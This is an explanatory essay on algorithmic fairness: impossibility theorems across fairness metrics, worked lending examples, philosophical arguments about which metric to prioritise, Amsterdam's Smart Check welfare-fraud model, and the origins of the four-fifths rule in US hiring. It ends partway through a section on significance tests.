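The identity also gives a rough idea of how much of the COMPAS disparity was unavoidable. By the reporters' counts, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 72 percent of Black reoffenders but only 52 percent of White reoffenders. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offset part of this effect.

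### The theorem for scores

Sorting defendants into two categories discards much of the information in a ten-point score, so the conflict might seem to come from the cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it also affects the scores themselves. They considered a score that estimates each person's probability of having an outcome, and set three conditions:

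- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome equals the score.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that the inputs fully determine each person's outcome.

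The loan example shows why. If the scores are calibrated, group A's scores must add up to 600, because 600 of its members would repay. Suppose those 600 people have an average score of 0.80. They account for 480 of the total, which leaves 120 for the 400 people who would default, an average of 0.30. Group B's scores must add up to 400. If its 400 good borrowers also average 0.80, they account for 320, which leaves 80 for the other 600 people, an average of 0.13. The people who would default therefore have different average scores in the two groups. More generally, if x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average score of people with it, calibration requires:

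(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

When a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups and the groups have different base rates, two other metrics can both be equal across the groups only if prediction is perfect. These metrics are the average score of people who have the predicted outcome and the average score of people who don't. Under perfect prediction, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.

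When base rates are equal, some score will always meet the conditions, but it may not be useful. To show that one exists, Kleinberg and colleagues give everyone the same score, which they concede is not very informative. They also point out that the theorem applies to any method of producing scores. A lender that replaced its model with loan officers who estimate each applicant's chance of repaying would face the same conflict.

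Researchers found similar conflicts long before COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) describes work from the 1960s and 1970s showing that several definitions of a fair educational or employment test could not all hold at once. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines seven metrics and identifies twelve combinations that can be met together but to which none of the other metrics can be added. Five of these contain three metrics and seven contain two. The lender could have both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 400 people from each group, if 320 of the 400 would repay in each. It would then accept 80 percent of the qualified applicants in group B but only 53 percent in group A.

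### A loan model with equalized odds

Suppose the lender gives up predictive parity and aims for equalized odds. Its second model keeps the first model's decisions for group A but changes those for group B. In both groups, it approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not.

| | Group A, both models | Group B, first model | Group B, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
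| Approved, would repay | 480 | 280 | 320 |
| Approved, would default | 120 | 70 | 180 |
| Refused, would repay | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Refused, would default | 280 | 530 | 420 |
| **Total approved** | **600** | **350** | **500** |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 11.7% | 30% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Impact ratio (relative to group A) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

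Group B receives 150 more loans, and the impact ratio rises from 0.58 to 0.83. Forty of the new borrowers repay and clearly gain. The other 110 default. They get to use the money, but may end up with debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record. The lender bears the losses unless it passes them on, for example by charging every borrower more, including those in group A.

The change could also harm group B later. An approved applicant from group B now has a 36 percent chance of defaulting, compared with 20 percent for one from group A. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that when the same score corresponds to different risks in two groups, decision-makers have an incentive to treat the groups differently. Similarly, a loan officer who noticed the difference among approved applicants might offer group B smaller loans.

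Much of this cost comes from equalizing the false positive rates. If the lender wanted only equal opportunity, it would still need to approve the 40 additional people who would repay, but it could try to do so while approving fewer than 110 more who would default. The first model was better at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B, where the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 58 points, compared with 50 points in group A. The second model reduced group B's gap to 50 points. In three datasets, Smola and Smola likewise found that exact equalized odds reduced predictive power only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

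Even the second model does not achieve demographic parity. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so when both groups have the same error rates:

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

Here that is 20 points × 0.50, or 10 points. To bring it to zero while the base rates differ, the lender would have to approve applicants who would default at the same rate as those who would repay, which would make the model useless for telling them apart. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict first under equalized odds and then under demographic parity.

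### How much a small tolerance helps

A lender does not need exact equality, and some of these conflicts may disappear if it accepts gaps of five points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But the lender needs to know how close to equal the base rates must be, or how close to perfect the prediction, and their theorem does not specify this.

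In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that would keep two groups within a given tolerance of each other, for many pairs of base rates. With no tolerance, combinations existed only when the base rates were equal. As the tolerance rose from zero to ten points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. These totals depend on how finely the researchers divided the scale, so only their relative size is meaningful. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained for base rates less than 20 points apart, and they report that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

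The room for meeting fairness metrics together depends on the base rates themselves as well as the gap between them. Base rates of 40 and 50 percent left more room than base rates of 10 and 20 percent, though both gaps are 10 points. The reason may be that Chouldechova's identity uses the odds, which differ by a factor of 1.5 in the first pair and 2.25 in the second.

More accurate models also make it easier to keep the gaps in several metrics small at once. The first loan model can't be adjusted to bring PPVs and both error rates within five points without changing group A's results. But suppose better data allowed the lender to approve 530 people in group A, 480 of whom would repay, and 350 in group B, 300 of whom would repay. The true positive rates would be 80 and 75 percent, the false positive rates 12.5 and 8.3 percent, and the PPVs about 91 and 86 percent. All three gaps would be within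 five points, although the selection rates would still be 18 points apart.

Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and American census records. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each one, an optimisation program searched for a set of people whose selection would keep the three metrics within a small tolerance, even though 30 percent of the selections were wrong. It found solutions for all but three combinations. For the Taiwanese loans, default rates were 21 percent for women and 24 percent for men, and the program found solutions whatever share of people it selected. For a German exam, the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones, and the program found no solution. A task about travel times had a slightly larger gap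 between racial groups, but their base rates ranged from 49 to 69 percent, and the program found solutions when it selected between 5 and 55 percent of people.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a lender could build such a model, because the program had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to select. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) objects that the approach assumes a model can produce any set of decisions on the test data. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such models.

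Selecting few people also makes the tolerance easier to meet. Suppose 60 percent of the population qualifies for a programme that selects 5 percent of people, and 70 percent of those selected qualify. The programme reaches only about 6 percent of those who qualify, so a five-point tolerance on the true positive rate hardly restricts it. This may explain why the Bangladeshi diabetes data had solutions when the programme selected 5 to 10 percent of patients, despite a 45-point gap between the base rates of women and men.

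Jiang and Dobriban tested the idea on models predicting outcomes they had not seen. They trained a neural network, then worked out which combinations of true and false positive rates it could achieve for each group. They chose the most accurate combination that met the fairness limits, and reached it by adjusting the cut-offs and making some decisions at random. The limits required the gaps between groups in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPVs to all stay within five points at once. The table gives their average results for two racial groups in the COMPAS data and five protected groups in a census dataset on income.

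| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | Census income, before | Census income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Selection rate gap | 28 points | 5 points | 25 points | 5 points |
| True positive rate gap | 27 points | 3 points | 24 points | 5 points |
| False positive rate gap | 19 points | 5 points | 9 points | 3 points |
| PPV gap | 7 points | 7 points | 23 points | 7 points |
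| False omission rate gap | 3 points | 15 points | 8 points | 23 points |

The PPV gap averaged slightly more than five points, but the researchers counted it as a pass because it was within the margin of error. The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because someone who predicted that no defendant in ProPublica's data would reoffend would be right about 55 percent of the time. The adjusted COMPAS model kept only about half of the original model's advantage over that guess. Even a version that used the test outcomes to choose the best settings reached only 62 percent accuracy.

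The last row shows the gap in false omission rates, which the four limits did not cover and which grew much wider in both datasets. The false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong, such as the share of refused loan applicants who would have repaid. When the researchers limited this gap as well as the gaps in true positive rates and PPVs, they often found no solution within five points. With a limit of ten points, accuracy on the census data fell to 57 percent or slightly less, and the gap in false positive rates grew to almost 60 points.

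For demographic parity and equalized odds, Smola and Smola give an exact minimum. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least:

difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

For the second loan model this is 10 points, so two tolerances of five points are just enough. The lender could meet both by approving 340 of the 400 qualified people in group B and 210 of the other 600. Group B's selection rate would then be 55 percent and each gap would be exactly five points, but the group's PPV would fall to 62 percent.

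A more accurate model makes this conflict worse because the better it separates people who would repay from people who would default, the more its approvals reflect the difference in base rates. In the example with better data, TPR − FPR is about 67 points in both groups, so the minimum rises to more than 13 points. Improving a model can therefore help it meet equalized odds and predictive parity together while making it harder to combine equalized odds with demographic parity.

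Smola and Smola also prove that a model can pass any finite list of fairness metrics and still fail another if the groups' data differ in some way, even when base rates are equal. The failed metric might be one that nobody has a reason to care about, so the result is a better argument for choosing metrics carefully than for adding more.

### Conflicts that come from the model or the data

A team can use these formulas to check whether a failed test was mathematically unavoidable. The first loan model failed the equal opportunity test, but under Chouldechova's identity, two groups can have equal PPVs and equal true positive rates as long as their false positive rates differ. The lender could achieve both by approving 400 people in group B, 320 of whom would repay. If its current scores can't identify those people, the failure is due to the model, and more informative data about group B might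 fix it.

Predictive parity can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the theorems. Chouldechova explains that even a calibrated score may lack predictive parity at a particular cut-off, because one group's scores may lie mostly just above the cut-off while another group's lie well above it. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the resulting gap in PPV is at most twice the largest calibration error. A lender whose calibration error never exceeds two percentage points could therefore keep the gap within four.

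Errors in the data can change some metrics and barely affect others. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's reporters had included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. This changed the PPVs but had little effect on the false positive rates, because those rates use only people with no new arrest. More seriously, the data record arrests, and police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. If they are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

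Suppose the lender finds a similar fault in its repayment records, and group B's true base rate is 50 percent instead of 40. If the second model's error rates stayed the same, correcting the records would reduce the difference in selection rates from ten percentage points to five.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes adjusting the data to represent a fair world, in which the groups are assumed to have equal base rates and the conflict between group metrics disappears. The paper describes this as justifiable if the difference in base rates comes entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. But those two causes have different consequences for a lender. If biased records make group B's repayment look worse than it is, correcting them gives a better estimate of who will repay. If past discrimination has left people in group B with lower incomes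 and they really do default more often, the adjusted data won't match the default rates the lender faces.

Equalizing base rates in a dataset can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that resampled hiring data to give groups the same base rate. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual metrics, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10 percent.

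An organisation can sometimes change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) analyses how people respond to the rewards and penalties attached to a decision. In its design, the organisation first equalizes the error rates, then adjusts each group's rewards or penalties until both groups behave the same way. Predictive parity and equal error rates can then hold together. For the lender, this might mean offering group B a larger discount for repaying on time.

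The drawback is that two people with the same decision may face different consequences because of their group, although Penn and Patty show that this is not always necessary. In lending, different discounts for different groups would raise the same legal problem as different cut-offs. They would also work only for borrowers who can choose whether to repay, and would do little for someone who has lost their job.

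## Deciding which metric takes priority, and who decides

The lender can't satisfy every fairness metric, so someone has to choose between its two models. The first has predictive parity, while the second has equalized odds instead and approves 150 more people from group B, 110 of whom default. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have defended several ways of making this choice, and these don't all lead to the same model.

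### Error rates and who bears the mistakes

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) separates what a score gives us reason to believe from what we ought to do about it. In one of her examples, a doctor recommended rabies shots for a baby after the mother found a bat in the house. The doctor thought infection was very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal, so wrongly doing nothing would have been far worse than treating the baby unnecessarily.

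Under predictive parity, a loan officer can believe that an approved applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying, whichever group they come from. Predictive parity doesn't determine how many good borrowers the lender may turn away to avoid one default. Hellman argues that a fair system weighs the two kinds of mistake in the same way for each group, and that the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate indicates whether it does. In the first loan model, this ratio is 1.5 for group A (30 percent to 20 percent) and 0.39 for group B (11.7 percent to 30 percent), so the model leans toward approval in group A and toward refusal in group B. In the second model, the ratio is 1.5 in both groups.

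Hellman does not think an unequal error ratio proves unfairness. She cites the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court could apply that standard to everyone and still make a different mix of mistakes among people arrested at random than among people arrested on strong evidence. Similarly, a lender that uses one cut-off for everyone will have different error ratios if one group contains more risky applicants. Hellman treats the disparity as a reason to look for two faults. The data may be wrong, as when arrest records are used to measure crime, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the decision then compounds. A parole board compounds an injustice if it keeps people in prison longer because they were abused as children, on the grounds that people with that history reoffend more often.

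Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate model, even if designers have to use race to build it. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for White defendants than for Black ones, and a model that uses race could consider housing only where it improves the prediction. She argues that American constitutional law allows more of this use of race than designers assume. Her argument therefore gives the lender a better reason to collect more informative data about group B than to adopt the second model as it stands.

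### Coin flips and calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests fairness metrics on an imaginary case in which nobody could complain of unfairness. Everyone receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses each coin's label as its holder's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 percent.

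In room 1, 12 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In room 2, 10 people have 60 percent coins and 10 have 40 percent coins. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm nevertheless fails most of the usual tests:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
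| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room 2 because the coins there are closer to fair and harder to predict. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. He therefore concludes that none of the metrics in the table is necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria he considers that he does not rule out, since people with the same score are equally likely to get heads in both rooms.

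This supports the first loan model less than it may seem, because predictive parity is among the metrics that fail. To apply Hedden's test, the lender would have to check whether each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups, which the approvals alone can't show. Both models could even use the same calibrated scores with different cut-offs. Hedden distinguishes fair predictions from fair decisions, and mentions separate cut-offs as one way to reduce the harm that fair predictions can do in an unjust society.

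Critics object that race is nothing like a randomly assigned room. Hedden agrees that race affects people's circumstances and behaviour, but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. A response summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts this for automated decisions in general, but argues that the coin example does not apply to most of the systems in use today and that the rejected metrics might still be necessary for some of them.

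Calibration has its own weakness, because a score can be calibrated for each group separately and still be wrong for people who belong to more than one. Suppose a lender's model gives 400 applicants a 70 percent chance of repaying, with 100 each of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. If 80 of the younger women, 60 of the older women, 60 of the younger men and 80 of the older men repay, the score is calibrated for both sexes and both age groups, but it overstates an older woman's chance of repaying by ten points. Calibrating for every combination of characteristics would eventually require perfect prediction.

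Hedden and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both accept that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in itself. The coin example is a good argument against automatically failing a model over such a gap, but not against a lender investigating it.

### One cut-off, set by costs and benefits

The computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel think that fairness concerns borderline cases. As Hedden explains their view, the least promising woman an employer accepts should be as promising as the least promising man it accepts. Error rates depend partly on people far from the borderline, so they can differ between men and women even when the employer applies the same cutoff to everyone.

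A lender can set its approval cutoff by comparing what it earns on a repaid loan with what it loses on a default. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $1,500. The lender breaks even on applicants with a 60 percent chance of repaying, because 0.6 × $1,000 equals 0.4 × $1,500. It would then approve everyone above 60 percent, regardless of group.

The second loan model can't be applying a single cut-off to accurate, calibrated scores. Of the 150 extra borrowers it approves in group B, 40 (27 percent) repay. Of the 400 people it refuses in group A, 120 (30 percent) would have repaid. Some refused applicants in group A must therefore have been better risks than some approved applicants in group B, and they would have reason to complain. At the prices above, the extra loans also earn $40,000 and lose $165,000, a net loss of $125,000.

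However, those prices include only the lender's costs. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from maximum profit, which builds in the decision-maker's interests and leaves out those of disadvantaged groups. He would prefer researchers to study how automated decisions affect welfare, both between and within groups. For the loan model, that would mean counting the job an applicant loses because they couldn't buy a car, and the damage a default does to their credit record. Counting these harms would move the cut-off, but wouldn't by itself justify a separate one for each group. Justifying a lower cut-off for group B would require showing that a loan does more good there, for example because its members have less wealth to fall back on.

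A single cut-off also offers little protection if the scores are as crude as a neighbourhood's average repayment rate.

### Equal selection rates as a response to injustice

Few people defend demographic parity as a general requirement. Hedden notes that even a perfect predictor would fail it whenever base rates differ. But that objection holds only if the outcome is a fair basis for the decision. If discrimination by employers makes one group default more often, a lender that predicts those defaults perfectly and refuses the loans harms the victims of that discrimination again, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

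To match group A's 60 percent selection rate, the lender would have to approve 600 people in group B, which is 250 more than in the first model and 100 more than in the second. Only 400 people in group B would repay, so at least 200 of the 600 would default even with a perfect model. If the lender's records understate how often group B repays, some of those expected defaulters would repay, and demographic parity would correct an error. But if the records are right, demographic parity would be a poor way to compensate people for discrimination at work, because it would leave many of them with debts they can't afford.

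Hedden suggests dealing with the underlying injustice separately, and compares the problem to charging drivers to enter a crowded city. The charge falls hardest on people with low incomes, but the city can charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners instead of abandoning the charge or devising complicated exemptions. He admits that separate remedies are often politically impossible, or beyond the powers of whoever designs the algorithm. A lender can't change the tax system, but it could offer smaller loans or more flexible repayment terms. These would address the hardship more directly than approving people for loans they are likely to default on.

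### Taking the loan models through a fairness tree

The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, warns that no single fairness metric fits every situation. Some teams choose one with a decision tree, such as the well-known fairness tree from Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models. Users first decide whether they care about representation (who gets selected) or errors. If they choose errors, they decide whether being selected helps or harms people, and then whose errors concern them most. The table applies the main branches to the two loan models.

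| Main concern | Rate to equalize | First model (A, B) | Second model (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Approvals, as a share of all applicants | 60%, 35% | 60%, 50% |
| Missed help, for all applicants | Good borrowers refused, as a share of all applicants | 12%, 12% | 12%, 8% |
| Missed help, for people refused | Share of them who would have repaid | 30%, 18% | 30%, 16% |
| Missed help, for good borrowers | Share of them refused | 20%, 30% | 20%, 20% |
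| Harm, for all applicants | Defaulters approved, as a share of all applicants | 12%, 7% | 12%, 18% |
| Harm, for people approved | Share of them who default | 20%, 20% | 20%, 36% |
| Harm, for people who would default | Share of them approved | 30%, 12% | 30%, 30% |

Most lenders would describe a loan as help. If they then focus on applicants who would repay, the metric is equal opportunity, which the second model passes. If they focus on all applicants, the first model gives exactly equal results, because it refuses 120 good borrowers in each group. If they also consider that a loan can ruin someone who can't repay it, they may follow the harm branch to predictive parity, which again favours the first model.

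The last step of the tree involves an implicit value judgement about whose errors matter most. ProPublica and Northpointe were divided over the same question in the COMPAS dispute, and the tree offers no way to settle it. A tree is still useful because a team that records its answers gives other people something specific to challenge, which is more than many official documents provide. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that AI-governance frameworks offer little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness, and so avoid setting priorities among values.

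### Asking the people affected

If the choice depends on values, the people affected by the decisions have a good claim to a say in it. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise to assess a credit model trained on German loan records. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose which inputs to check for unfairness, matched each one to a metric, and set the largest deviation they would accept.

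The researchers included 26 of the 30 participants in their analysis. The other four thought a fair model should judge only whether applicants could afford the loan, and one of them wanted everyone to "go from the same litmus paper". Leaving them out made the analysis more consistent but removed the participants whose views seem closest to favouring a single cut-off for all applicants.

Participants chose an average of six inputs out of 20. The most popular were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. Fifteen people also wanted to check whether the model penalised applicants who had not given a phone number, which no discrimination law covers. Twenty participants used different metrics for different inputs. Of the 128 pairings of input and metric they made, none used demographic parity and 31 used counterfactual fairness, which in this study meant that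 changing one input alone should not change the decision. Another 28 used metrics that participants designed themselves, mostly by combining existing ones.

The average tolerance was 6.0 percent for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2 percent for equalized odds on foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues call these limits stricter than a customary 10 percent and a legal benchmark of 20 percent. But each average comes from only five people, and the 20 percent figure comes from reading an impact ratio of 0.80 as a 20-point gap. If a lender approves 60 percent of group A, a ratio of 0.80 allows group B's rate to fall to 48 percent, a gap of 12 points. The legal benchmark also applies to groups' overall selection rates. Participants could have compared those rates by choosing demographic parity, but none did.

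The wording may also have encouraged low numbers, because the researchers asked how much "unfairness" participants would accept. The tasks didn't attach any downside to a stricter limit, such as fewer loans or more defaults. The study is weaker evidence for a 3 percent threshold than for the finding that potential borrowers and experts care about different inputs and metrics.

Individual preferences still have to become one requirement. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried a procedure for this with 18 potential borrowers who had no AI background. Each person first met a researcher, explored eight metrics with an interactive tool, ranked their top three and gave reasons and tolerances. They then met in teams to review the definitions and negotiate a metric everyone could support. The procedure helped them express their preferences and work through their differences, but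 they were all potential borrowers. A real negotiation would probably be harder, since earlier research on loans found that data scientists tended to prefer group metrics while lending experts focused on individual fairness.

Other people can't reliably speak for those affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions, in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded accurate guesses.

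### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experiment with a welfare-fraud model shows these choices in practice. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, so a wrong selection can harm applicants even if they eventually receive the money. Journalists later obtained several versions of the model and had the city run tests for them. They published their findings in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in an article that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

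The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This metric corresponds to the branch of the fairness tree for harm to all applicants. The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged, because it thought that metric focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

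Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

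Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged under the city's metric, while Dutch applicants fared worse under the metric it rejected. The city's reasoning seems sound, because the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong. But its metric also counts people who did need investigating, which makes the disparity look smaller. Among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70 percent more likely to be flagged.

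To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap in their false discovery rates grew. So did an existing disparity between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

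The city then tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess partly to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed the excess, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since splitting 1,600 applications by group and outcome leaves few in each category.

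The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives and an inconclusive bias analysis. The journalists' account seems more reliable because it gives separate results for each group. But the journalists also report that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side had a direct comparison of the two methods.

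Welfare recipients had opposed the project long before the pilot. The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end. It objected to using characteristics such as year of birth, to processing so much personal data when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project. A different fairness metric would not have resolved most of these objections, because the council doubted that the city should be scoring applicants at all. Project manager Paul de Koning thought the council would never have approved the project.

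The elected city council did not learn of the pilot until the month it was due to start. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. A few months later he told a council meeting that he would have found an algorithm with so much bias "very difficult to justify". The city estimated that it had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. De Koning's team had wanted about another year to improve the model.

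Stopping the model did not make the process fair. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own tests, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published their investigation.

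## Setting a threshold for hiring: the four-fifths rule and significance tests

An organisation that has chosen a fairness metric must still decide how large a disparity it will accept. In American hiring, the best-known threshold is an impact ratio of 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, their usual term for disparate impact. Courts have mostly relied on significance tests, which measure how easily chance could have produced the gap. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same hiring data, and neither settles whether an employer has broken the law.

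### From a California compromise to a federal guideline

The rule first appeared in 1972, in guidelines from California's Fair Employment Practice Commission. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, looked for an official explanation of why the state chose four-fifths and found none. They quote an account from a practitioner's guide by Dan Biddle that traces the number to two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the consultants who would enforce the guidelines had no practical way to run one. The drafters also disagreed about the ratio. One camp wanted 70 percent and another 90, so they settled on 80. An employer that passed the 80 percent test would not also need to go through a significance test.

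Nothing in this account connects 0.80 to evidence about how much discrimination a given ratio indicates. A slightly different committee might have chosen 0.75 or 0.85.

In 1974 the Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which monitored companies with government contracts, began using the ratio as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Four federal agencies wrote it into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Until then, agencies had given employers differing guidance about pre-employment tests. The largest enforcer, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), also had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to pick out the serious ones. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

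### What the Guidelines count as adverse impact

The 1979 document gives the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 White applicants (60 percent) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30 percent). The impact ratio is 0.50, which usually indicates adverse impact. In another example, the employer hires 60 percent of White applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The last three groups' ratios to the highest rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only American Indian applicants fall below the four-fifths threshold, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

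The second example leaves out how many people applied, so a reader can't tell whether the gap might be chance. The Guidelines deal with this in a set of exceptions that popular versions of the rule tend to omit:

- A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying.
- A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.
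- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can consider results from a longer period, or from the same procedure elsewhere.
- When an employer has not kept the required records and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

The exception for recruiting matters because encouraging more people to apply can lower an employer's ratio. Suppose a company hires 24 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.83. It then advertises to women with less experience, 100 more apply, and it hires 10 of them. The company has now hired 30 women instead of 20, but that is only 15 percent of the women who applied, so the ratio drops to 0.63.

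The Guidelines apply the ratio to race, sex and ethnic group in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. They expressly exclude the federal laws on age and disability discrimination. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is supposed to justify it, usually with a validation study, which tests whether the procedure measures or predicts how well people do the job. These studies are technical and expensive, and an employer that stayed above 0.80 could generally avoid one, so the number had more influence than a rule of thumb normally would.

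### Counting standard deviations

A significance test measures how surprising the actual results would be if group membership made no difference. The Supreme Court took this approach in 1977 in *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about grand juries in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79 percent of the population, so random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The actual number was 339. The Court calculated that this was about 29 standard deviations below the expected number, and remarked that a difference of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It repeated the point that year in a case about hiring teachers.

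To compare two groups of applicants, an analyst can calculate:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for everyone combined. z is the gap between the two groups' rates, measured in standard deviations. By chance alone, z would be above 2 or below −2 about 5 percent of the time, and above 3 or below −3 about 0.3 percent of the time.

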